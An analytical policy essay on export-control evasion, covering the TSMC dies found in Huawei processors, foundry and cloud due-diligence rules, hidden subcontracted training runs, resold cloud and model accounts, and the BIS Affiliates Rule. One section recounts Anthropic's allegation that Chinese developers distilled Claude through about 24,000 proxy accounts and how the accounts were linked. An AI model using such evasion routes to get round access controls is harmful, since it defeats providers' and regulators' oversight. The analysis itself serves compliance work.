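News broke in October 2024 that researchers had taken apart an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei and found a chip made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The chip matched one TSMC was making for another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denies doing business with Huawei. Subcontracted training could work similarly, with an ordinary-looking customer using a cloud provider's machines to train a model for somebody else.

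### How a foundry serves a design company

Most companies that design advanced chips have no factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. The foundry prints many copies of the design, called dies, onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Either the foundry or a packaging company chosen by the designer then cuts up the wafer and packages the dies, often several together with memory, to make a finished processor. A foundry that ships the dies to a packaging company may never see the finished processor.

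A foundry knows exactly how big a die is and which manufacturing process it used, but it may not know what the chip can do. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), contracts can forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's confidential design file. Even a foundry that reads the file may struggle to work out the chip's performance.

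### From Sophgo's order to Huawei's processor

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that dismantles electronics to study the parts, examined Huawei's Ascend 910B and found that TSMC had made its chip. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) made the finding public on 22 October. TSMC had already heard about it and told the US government. According to Clarke's *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*, TSMC also stopped shipments to Sophgo, whose chip reportedly matched the one in the 910B. Sophgo is linked to Bitmain, which makes machines for mining bitcoin. A later teardown found TSMC dies in Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C.

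Sophgo said on its website that it had never had a direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, Huawei told Bloomberg that the 910B did not exist. That claim is hard to reconcile with TechInsights having taken one apart.

A teardown can show who made a die, but not how it reached Huawei. Sophgo might have ordered the dies for Huawei, or sold them to someone who passed them on. In an August 2026 letter to BIS, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, called Sophgo a front company for Huawei and said it had ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products.

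Moolenaar's letter puts the number of dies in the "millions". This is consistent with analysts' estimate of nearly 3 million, reported in Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers. Each would have to yield about 60 working dies to reach 3 million, which is plausible for a large AI chip. The 910C uses two of these dies, so 3 million would be enough for 1.5 million processors.

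In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies to its Entity List, including Sophgo. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. American law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would explain the figure. In his letter, written almost two years after the teardown, Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential". TSMC has said that it stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

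### Why the order passed

Sophgo was a real chip designer, unlike Janford Realtor or Hao Global, so ordering AI chips was natural for it. It was not on an American blacklist at the time, and it paid for its orders.

When the teardown became public, Tom's Hardware thought it impossible for Huawei to sneak such a complex design past TSMC through an intermediary. If Moolenaar is right, that was too optimistic. An engineer can recognise a design for a powerful AI chip without knowing who will use the chip.

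TSMC could have asked Sophgo which product needed so many large dies and who was buying it. Sophgo could have lied, but it would have had to invent customers for more than a million processors, and TSMC could have checked by calling some of the customers it named.

Since 2023, BIS had told foundries to investigate any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use. But BIS later concluded that some chips with fewer transistors were powerful enough to need a licence. A customer could also order dies just below the limit and have a packaging company combine them into a much more powerful processor.

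### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, under which foundries can no longer rely solely on a customer's own description of a chip. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, BIS now presumes that the chip is a data-centre AI chip subject to export controls. There are three ways to overcome the presumption.

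- **A trusted designer.** The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized". As Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework Limiting the Diffusion* (2025) explains, it must also supply a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the controlled level.
- **A count by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other countries under an American arms embargo, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
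- **A count by an approved packaging company.** One of 24 companies that BIS has vetted packages the chip and makes the same statement.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry calculates the transistor count itself instead of relying on the designer's figure. It multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that its process can fit into a square millimetre. If that number is 90 million, a die of 600 square millimetres counts as 54 billion transistors, well over the limit. If the designer splits it into two dies of 300 square millimetres, each counts as 27 billion, but BIS applies the limit to the whole package, which still counts as 54 billion.

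Approved designers are companies that American officials have vetted. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, Apple and Sony. Officials consider a company's compliance record, any doubts about its ownership and whether they need to visit it before approving it. Companies with an ultimate parent in China cannot join the list, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information. Listed companies must promptly report any important change in the facts they gave.

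Authorized designers have not yet been through this vetting. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, and neither they nor their ultimate parent may be in an embargoed country. They must also agree to give the foundry information about themselves. The foundry reports to BIS every quarter on what it sold them and completes a customer-vetting form, which includes questions such as whether anyone seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination. The foundry must investigate any unexplained "yes" before it goes ahead.

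Authorized status was meant to be largely temporary. From April 2026, a designer would have had to apply for approval and would have kept its status for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026, partly to give BIS more time to process applications.

The rule would probably have stopped Sophgo's order. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have been approved or authorized. If it had asked TSMC to ship unpackaged dies, TSMC could not have attested to the finished product either, and would have needed a licence.

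But the rule offers less protection against a designer that BIS already trusts. If an approved designer lent its name to Huawei and supplied a false datasheet, the foundry could accept it without counting the chip's transistors. The foundry also doesn't have to file quarterly reports on approved designers. BIS assumes that approved designers would not risk their reputations this way, which seems reasonable for Apple but less so for a small designer in financial trouble. An AI regulator should therefore keep asking licensed developers whom they are working for, even those it knows well.

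### What changed in November 2026

For more than a year, it was unclear whether foundries had to follow the rule. The rule presumes that a chip is controlled, but the requirement for a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued the same month. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in July 2026 that this had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of its force. Moolenaar thought it was unclear whether the rule still applied and asked BIS to confirm that it did, adding that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had kept following it. BIS had confirmed in May 2026 that companies with a Chinese ultimate parent still needed licences, but this did little to catch a front company whose parent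 the foundry did not know.

The November 2026 rule on remote access also changed the foundry rule. *US Closes "Fast Track" for AI Chips Routed Through Southeast Asia* (Lee Hyung-doo, 2026) explains that some designers can no longer use either transistor count to overcome the presumption and can now do so only through approved or authorized status. This applies to designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, or countries of concern such as China and Russia.

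According to Lee, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a disguised company in Southeast Asia and dividing an AI chip into parts that each stay below the limit. The package-wide count already covers two dies in one package, but not a buyer who orders many small packages and connects them on a circuit board. The change will also affect honest companies. Lee says the counts were used mainly by small designers without approval, and that Samsung and five other South Korean companies on the list of approved packagers could suffer. A start-up in Singapore designing a chip for cars may now have to satisfy American officials about itself, even if its chip is far too weak to train a large model.

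### Whose training run is it?

In subcontracted training, provider P corresponds to TSMC, company A to Sophgo, A's client E to Huawei, and the finished model to the dies. Company A holds a licence for a run of 10^26 operations.

The regulator could apply to A the approach BIS takes to unknown designers. It would presume that a run above the licensing threshold might be for someone else, and A would have to name its client or show that it had none. The evidence would overlap with the control factors that Korean courts and the FCC use, but P would see only part of it.

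| Evidence | What would suggest that the run is for E | What P can see |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | E orders a model and pays A for it | Only its own contract with A |
| Data and code | E supplies them | How much data arrives and from which internet address, but normally not what it contains |
| Direction of the work | E's engineers choose the data and decide when to stop | Which accounts log in, but not who tells A's staff what to do |
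| Destination of the weights | E receives them | How much data leaves and where it goes first |

P can also measure how much computing the run uses, which, like a transistor count, does not depend on the customer's word. But a transistor count shows whether a chip is powerful enough to be subject to controls, which matters whoever ordered it. Measuring the run would only confirm that A needs a licence, which A already has.

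Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which normally hides a customer's work from the provider, could eventually let customers prove facts such as what type of data they trained on, without revealing anything else. A might then prove that it had trained on the dataset described in its licence application. This would help if the regulator had already established where the dataset came from, but E could have given it to A before A applied.

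### A warning sign for cloud providers

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created export controls on the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. It also added a "red flag" for cloud providers, a warning sign of one form of this problem that they should look into before going ahead.

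The red flag applied when a provider helped train such a model for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and a list of close allies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) explains that weights are easy to send abroad, so the provider risked helping its customer break the law. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence itself or tell the customer to get one.

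This question was useful because it covered the finished model as well as the customer's identity. It would have worked best when the foreign company was P's own customer. If A was American and E was foreign, the words "for an entity" could be read to cover E, but P would have had no obvious reason to suspect that E existed and would have had to rely on A's answer.

BIS never enforced this part of the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the category of controlled weights that the red flag depended on.

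According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the new control on remote access applies to significant computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies. "For" might include a run that A carries out on behalf of a Chinese client. But the control depends on who benefits from the computing, not on where the weights go, and it would not apply if E were Brazilian or Indian.

### A trains a model for E

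Suppose E pays A $300 million to train a model. P charges A $260 million for the chips, which leaves A $40 million for its work.

In the first version, A names E in its licence application and includes the contract. The regulator finds out who owns E, inspects its security and asks what E wants the model for. It then issues a licence that names E as the only recipient and gives the address of the storage system to which the weights may go.

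P now knows that the licence allows E's engineers to log in and E to send training data, so neither alarms it. At the end of the run, P checks that the weights go to the storage system named on the licence. If A asks to send them somewhere else, P can hold the transfer and call the regulator.

In the second version, the regulator would refuse E because its security is poor, so A applies in its own name and says it is training the model for its own product. E sends its data to A's office, and A uploads it to P. E's engineers send instructions to A's staff, who log in and carry them out. A pays P from its own bank account and downloads the weights to its office. A week later, A gives them to E.

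P could repeat every check from the first version and find nothing wrong. Even a careful P would have little time to react at the end. A run of this size might produce a model with about a trillion parameters, which would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A could download the file in less than half an hour over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection and store it on a portable drive.

Someone with access to A's records could discover the arrangement much more easily. A's accounts would show $300 million from E, and its staff would have months of messages from E's engineers. The regulator could also return six months later to see the product A said it was building. A might have kept a copy of the model to show, but it would struggle more to produce customers and sales staff.

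If declaring E adds a year to the application, some honest companies will be tempted to leave E out, even though the regulator would have approved it. The regulator could reduce that temptation by deciding quickly on clients it has already examined, much as BIS's list of approved designers saves a foundry from investigating Nvidia every time Nvidia places an order.

### No die to take apart

TechInsights could expose the match because Huawei's processor physically contained a die that somebody else had made, and anyone who obtained the processor could open it and examine the die. E, by contrast, can keep its model on its own servers and let customers see only the answers, or use it internally without telling anyone that it exists.

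An inspector who obtained E's weights could compare them with a record of A's. The simplest record would be a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, which A could be required to give the regulator at the end of the run. But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, so E could defeat this check by training the model for a few more minutes. Comparing the two sets of weights directly would be more reliable, because a little extra training usually changes most of them only slightly. The regulator would need access to E's weights and either A's full weights or a carefully designed summary of them. A would reasonably worry that someone could steal its most valuable asset from the regulator.

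Even a perfect comparison would come after E already had the whole model. TSMC, by contrast, could at least refuse to make more dies after the teardown.

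## Resold cloud and model accounts

A reseller only passes on access, whereas Company A does the work itself in subcontracted training. The provider may have checked the reseller thoroughly and still know nothing about the reseller's customers. Chinese universities have bought American cloud services through resellers. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, says three Chinese developers used resold accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

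### Universities and their suppliers

Chinese public bodies publish many of their purchases. In August 2024 Reuters reported on more than 50 tender documents from the previous year, in an article VOA carried as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. At least 11 Chinese institutions had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS) but went through Chinese intermediaries. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, described a second Reuters review, which covered 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026.

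| Buyer | Supplier | What the records list | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, 2024 | Yunda Technology | An AWS account with A100 and H100 chips | 200,000 yuan |
| Zhejiang Lab, 2024 | Not given | AWS computing for its own language model. The lab says it never went ahead | 184,000 yuan |
| Sichuan University, 2024 | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | 40 million tokens (pieces of words) from OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Not given |
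| An institute of the University of Science and Technology of China, 2024 | Hefei Advanced Computing Center | 500 servers with eight A100s each, from an unnamed cloud provider | Not given |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, January 2026 | Little-known Chinese companies | Two seven-month rentals of servers with eight H200s each | 882,700 yuan in total |

Most of these purchases were tiny. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000), enough for 14,000 chip-hours at $2 each. Company A's run of 10^26 operations needs 130 million chip-hours.

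Northwestern Polytechnical does research on military aircraft and missiles and has been on the US Entity List since 2001. The listing does not seem to have made computing expensive for it. If each of its two contracts covered one server, it paid about 11 yuan, or $1.50, per chip-hour. Another Chinese university's supplier offered H800s at 10 yuan.

The order for 500 servers is the exception. Its 4,000 A100s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could do about 3.9 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would pass ControlAI's proposed licensing threshold of 10^25 in less than eight months. Reuters could not find out who owned the cloud.

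AWS told Reuters it complies with all applicable US laws. Microsoft did not respond. OpenAI said it does not support its own services in China and that Microsoft's policies govern the version on Microsoft's cloud. Two former Amazon executives said the company had sales teams dedicated to Chinese clients. After Reuters contacted the company, Amazon edited dozens of Chinese-language posts to note which services were unavailable in China, and deleted several promotional posts without giving a reason.

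AWS could have found Shenzhen University by searching the same public databases as the reporters. A private developer has no duty to publish its tenders, so AWS would have to get its name from Yunda.

### Whether the sales were lawful

The 2024 cloud purchases were lawful because American export rules did not yet restrict remote rental. The 2026 rentals are harder to judge, since the records contain little about where the servers were or how the suppliers got the chips. Northwestern Polytechnical awarded its H200 contracts in January, months before licensed H200s began to reach China. So the servers were probably either outside China, where renting them was generally still lawful, or in China without a licence. The university also rented older A100s, which could have entered China legally before the US restricted them in October 2022.

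BIS's January 2026 policy includes safeguards against remote use, but they cover only chips exported under that policy. The university, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters.

Some institutions bought the chips outright. Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) says CNN found at least six blacklisted universities that had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips, two of them within the previous few months. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists four A100s that a state-owned research institute got from a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Nvidia presumably had no contract with that supplier, so it could not have enforced any resale terms.

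### 24,000 accounts for copying Claude

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese developers distilled Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

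None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Fortune (2026) discussed where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic also says the accounts broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China, so its complaint does not depend on distillation being wrong in itself.

According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other models on a large scale. A proxy opens many accounts with Anthropic and with cloud platforms that offer Claude, and spreads its customers' requests across them. When Anthropic closes one account, the proxy opens another. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those from unrelated customers.

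Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. A programmer who uses Claude every day could easily reach that in a month or two, so a limit on each account would either fail to catch the copying or annoy many ordinary customers.

### Signals that link accounts

Anthropic therefore looked for accounts that behaved as if one organisation controlled them. It says the accounts in DeepSeek's case shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times, apparently to spread the load. It also says it traced accounts to particular researchers at the company through metadata, the technical information that accompanies a request.

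Moonshot allegedly used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as a group. Anthropic says it linked them to Moonshot because metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, then compared the timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic allegedly moved to it within 24 hours.

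The content of the requests helped too. One prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people doing the same things on their own platforms.

Some of these signals are much stronger than others. Two strangers may well send requests at the same time of day or through the same internet address, especially if they use the same proxy. A shared bank card is better evidence, although a proxy may use one card to pay for hundreds of unrelated customers. A match with a named employee is stronger still, but that employee may be an engineer acting alone. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with "high confidence", but its post only summarises the evidence and doesn't include the underlying records. Anthropic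 also competes with all three companies and campaigns for tighter export controls, so outsiders have reason to want those records before treating the attributions as settled.

The figures also don't show how many accounts Anthropic missed. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. By the end of the campaign, though, Anthropic had answered 13 million of MiniMax's requests.

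### Ownership rules and the people who get round them

In 2024 Anthropic let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies use Claude if they were in a country it served. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended that in September 2025. The company now refuses any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a region Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. According to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), no American AI company had limited sales in this way before.

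Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad may find this hard to resist. It also feared that subsidiaries would distil its models.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to China's military, but that list does not forbid these sales, which were legal.

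OpenAI told the newspaper that it serves Chinese-owned companies where it can watch for breaches of its rules, according to InternetUA's *Subsidiaries of Chinese Tech Giants Had Access to OpenAI and Google Models* (2026). In June it cut off users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and told the US government. Google said its terms in Singapore and Hong Kong prohibit distillation, but conceded that restrictions based on location alone are easy to evade.

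A provider can at least identify a subsidiary that opens an account in its own name, and OpenAI knew which users to suspend. Banning such accounts may lead the same company to use a proxy, and the provider then has to work out who the real customer is. But OpenAI's approach depends on detecting distillation after it has given the customer access, and by then the customer may have many of the answers it wanted.

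Anthropic's ban has been hard to enforce. The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) says Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a very large distillation campaign in mid-June. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reportedly reached Claude's coding tool through cloud providers and overseas affiliates. Five employees of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, told the Financial Times that their employer did not help them get Claude but had begun reimbursing engineers for personal subscriptions, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Steps Up Efforts to Stop Chinese Firms Using Claude by Indirect Routes*.

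An ownership rule cannot catch those subscriptions at sign-up, because the customer is a person with a real name and bank card. Only ByteDance's expense records would connect the account to the company. A proxy can also pass the ownership test, since the developers who buy from it do not need to own any part of it.

### Using a model and training one

The Claude case shows that a determined buyer can hide behind thousands of accounts, but it would be wrong to conclude that a developer could hide a frontier training run the same way. The amounts of computing are completely different. Suppose that each exchange involved 5,000 tokens and that Claude needed 200 billion operations per token. The whole campaign would then have used:

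16,000,000 × 5,000 × (2 × 10^11) = 1.6 × 10^22 operations

That is about 6,000 times less than Company A's run. Even if the exchanges were ten times longer than assumed, it would still be about 600 times less.

A training run is also harder to split across accounts than a series of questions to Claude. Claude can answer each question separately, so a proxy that loses one account sends the next question through another. A training run needs its chips to work together. Sharing 60,000 chips among 24,000 accounts would give each account only two or three, which looks innocent, but P would have to connect them all for 90 days. If P cut the customer off halfway, the customer could keep a saved copy of the model but would struggle to find another 60,000 chips quickly.

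A developer that wants to train through a reseller therefore needs one big allocation, which P will know about, but P may not know whose it is. If A rents the chips and lets C use them, P can't find C by linking accounts, because there is only one. P would have to look for signs that C's engineers are using A's account, much as Anthropic says it found Moonshot's senior staff. C could make this harder by having its engineers connect through A's computers. P would also normally lack the kind of content that helped Anthropic.

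Distillation might also let a developer stay below a licensing threshold that it would otherwise have crossed. The developer trains its model on Claude's answers, using chips that Anthropic cannot see, and good answers may let the model reach a given level of ability with less computing. A regulator could ask licence applicants where their training data came from, but a developer below the threshold would not have to apply.

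### What a provider can require of a reseller

P has a contract with A but not with C. P can still make A accept conditions, and can shut off the chips if A breaks them.

The most useful condition is that A must name its customers to P before they start. P could then compare C's name with the licence and ask the regulator about any mismatch. A should also have to run the same identity checks on C that P runs on its own customers, because otherwise C will choose whichever seller checks less. The US cloud rule proposed in 2024 would have required much the same of foreign resellers.

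A ban on further resale matters because each extra seller makes the name less reliable. If A sells to B and B sells to C, A can truthfully name B as its customer and know nothing about C. P could allow exceptions if A got permission first and B accepted the same conditions.

An audit can test whether A is telling the truth. Suppose P supplies A with 130 million chip-hours, and A's invoices to its named customers add up to 30 million. The auditor should ask what happened to the other 100 million. If A says it used them for its own model, the auditor can ask to meet the engineers and see the project. The auditor should also call some of the customers.

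Conditions have little effect unless someone checks compliance. AWS told Reuters in 2024 that customers who reached Claude through its Bedrock service had to accept Anthropic's terms, which prohibited access from China. Ant Group nevertheless reportedly used cloud providers as one of its routes two years later. A provider earns money from every chip-hour a reseller buys, so it may not check resellers carefully. The auditor should therefore report to the regulator as well as to P.

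### Small customers and privacy

Checking every customer would be expensive. If establishing who owns a company takes $300 of staff time, a customer who spends $100 a month may not be worth having, though the same amount is negligible on C's order of $260 million. A uniform rule would hurt resellers' smallest customers most, such as a two-person start-up or a university department with no credit history.

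For training, P could safely exempt small customers. Sixty-four H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed would take more than 12 years to do 10^25 operations. A could therefore name only customers above that size and keep ordinary billing records for the rest, in case an auditor needed them. C might try to pose as a lot of small customers, but it would need more than 900 connected accounts of 64 chips each to do A's run.

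Model providers cannot easily make the same exemption, because the accounts that matter to them are small. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters used most. Part of the burden will fall on honest students and new companies, who tend to have the fewest documents to show.

Monitoring can also drive away customers who object to being watched. *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* (Hale, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, tracked whether people were using it from China. The ban will not matter much to Anthropic, which does not want Alibaba as a customer, but a hospital or law firm might also dislike a tool that reports where its staff are.

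Resellers have a commercial reason not to name their customers. P may sell computing directly and develop its own models, so it could use A's customer list to poach customers and learn which rivals are about to train a large model. A could instead send the names to the regulator or an independent checker, who would tell P only whether to release the chips. P would still need a way to report suspicious use, because the checker would know C's name but would not see who was logging in.

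## The US Affiliates Rule: when a subsidiary is treated as its owner

In September 2025, the month Anthropic began refusing companies that were more than half Chinese-owned, BIS adopted a similar test for its Entity List. The new Affiliates Rule extended the licence requirement for listed companies to their subsidiaries. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, and it was still suspended in early December 2026. Its method of counting ownership could help an AI regulator decide which related companies a ban on one developer should cover, but it is a poor guide to which ones a licence should cover.

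### Legally distinct companies

Before the rule, a listing covered only the company BIS had named and any part of it in the same country that was not "legally distinct". A branch office belongs to the same legal entity, so the listing covered it even if it traded under another name. A subsidiary is a separate company, so exporters could generally treat it like any other customer until BIS listed it too. The exception was a customer acting as "an agent, a front, or a shell" for the listed company, according to JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*. Exporters had to find out what a customer was really doing to know whether the exception applied.

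A listed company could therefore register a new subsidiary and order through it. *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document that contains the Affiliates Rule, describes BIS repeatedly issuing rules to add such subsidiaries to the list. Each addition needed a majority vote of an interagency committee, whereas the listed company only had to fill in a form to register another subsidiary.

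### Adding up the owners

Under the Affiliates Rule, a foreign company faces Entity List restrictions if listed companies own at least 50 percent of it, directly or through other companies. BIS adds up the stakes of different listed owners and, if their restrictions differ, applies the strictest. The rule also counts stakes held by companies on a separate list of military end users and by some people and companies under Treasury sanctions.

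Suppose two listed companies, X and Y, own 30 and 25 percent of company T. Together they own 55 percent, so the rule covers T. If BIS normally refuses licences for X but considers each application for Y on its merits, it will normally refuse licences for T. BIS gives an example with stakes of 35 and 15 percent, and says that swapping them would make no difference. Mondaq's *BIS Expands Impact of US Export Controls With 50 Percent Rule* points out that the owner with the strictest terms may hold as little as 1 percent, provided other listed owners bring the total to 50 percent.

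Now suppose that X owns 60 percent of company M, which owns 60 percent of company N. The official method takes one link at a time. X owns at least half of M, so M is restricted. M then counts as a restricted owner of at least half of N, so N is restricted too, even though multiplying the stakes gives X an economic share of only 36 percent in N.

BIS took this approach from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs American financial sanctions. In one of OFAC's examples, a sanctioned person owns 50 percent of a company that owns 50 percent of another, and the sanctions cover both companies. In a chain of five such links, the sanctions would still cover the last company, even though the person's economic share of it would be about 3 percent.

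The method can also miss a company that X mostly owns. In an example from the law firm Davis Polk, X owns 49 percent of M, M owns 60 percent of N, and X owns the other 40 percent of N directly. X's economic share of N is:

0.49 × 0.60 + 0.40 = 0.694, or about 69 percent

But X owns less than half of M, so M's stake in N does not count toward X's, and X's own 40 percent is not enough. OFAC would not treat N as sanctioned, and Davis Polk expects BIS to count ownership the same way.

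The method makes more sense as a rough measure of voting power than as a measure of X's share, since it restricts a company in which X has 36 percent and spares one in which X has 69 percent. In the first chain, X can outvote the other shareholders of M, and M can outvote those of N. In the second, X's votes alone cannot decide how M will vote.

### The Treasury's older rule

OFAC published its 50 percent rule in 2014 and says it had applied it since at least 2008. Its consequences are harsher than the export rule's, because Americans must freeze a sanctioned company's property and generally may not deal with the company, while an exporter can ask BIS for a licence. BIS chose the same percentage partly because exporters were already checking for it. But Nixon Peabody's *BIS issues Affiliates Rule* (2025) calls the BIS version "significantly broader", because it adds up stakes across several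 lists and applies the strictest owner's terms.

The Affiliates Rule also made sellers responsible for finding out who owned their customers. A seller who knew that a listed company had a stake in a customer, but not its size, had to find out or apply for a licence, unless an exception applied. A seller who got the ownership wrong could be liable even when acting in good faith, whereas section 744.24, the later rule on renting out computing power, depends on what the seller knew.

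### A 49 percent stake with full control

Suppose a listed firm, X, owns 49 percent of company K, and a businessman owns the other 51 percent but lets X choose the directors, pay the bills and direct the engineers. X would count as controlling K under any of the tests of practical control that Korean courts and the FCC use. But the Affiliates Rule would not cover K, because BIS has confirmed that the rule does not extend to companies that a listed firm controls without owning half, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*. If X had started with 51 percent, it could have taken K outside the rule by selling 2 percent to a friend.

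BIS does treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a red flag, which the seller must investigate. The seller needs a licence if it finds that K is buying on X's behalf. If K is buying for its own use, the rule does not stop the sale, even though X runs K. BIS can still add K to the Entity List by name if it has specific evidence of a risk.

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) goes further, warning that sanctions still apply when an owner gives up property only on paper. In one example, a company under sanctions for drug trafficking reincorporated under a new name, with new nominal owners, and carried on as before. In another, the Russian billionaire Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his four young children, and OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in them. The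 warning signs include a price that makes no commercial sense, a buyer who knows nothing about the business and a transfer just before or after the owner comes under sanctions.

Commentators disagree about how much of the old rule survives. Davis Polk's *OFAC guidance on “sham transactions” erodes the Fifty Percent Rule for ownership* (2026) argues that OFAC has blurred the line between ownership and control without admitting it. OFAC penalised some firms that had relied on legal advice based on its published rule, and many of its warning signs have innocent explanations. For example, honest business partners would also want to buy someone out around the time he came under sanctions. An article carried by Mondaq is less critical of the change, describing the 50 percent rule as "a floor, not a ceiling".

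### What has applied since the suspension

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 and provided for it to return automatically on 10 November 2026. The White House presented the suspension as part of a trade arrangement with China, although it applied to every country, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

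Days before the rule's suspension was due to end, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason, but Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China simultaneously extended its own suspension of controls on those entities, also for two months, and attributed this to its trade talks with the United States. The two extensions were very probably part of the same bargain.

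For now, BIS again has to name each subsidiary it wants to restrict, as it did when it blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in November 2026. If Megaspeed had registered a seventh affiliate the next day, the listing would not have covered the new company unless it was acting as a front for one of the listed ones. The Affiliates Rule would have covered it automatically.

The suspension does not affect a separate rule, in force since November 2023, that requires a licence to sell advanced AI chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever those companies are located.

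Some exporters doubted this because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had moved part of the requirement into the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the older requirement still applied. It let genuine data-centre operators that otherwise followed the export rules continue, until further notice, to use the chips they had. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that Beijing criticised the guidance, though lawyers saw it more as a clarification than a new restriction. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* advises sellers to establish where a customer's parent is based before shipping, and to review past sales if they had assumed the requirement had lapsed.

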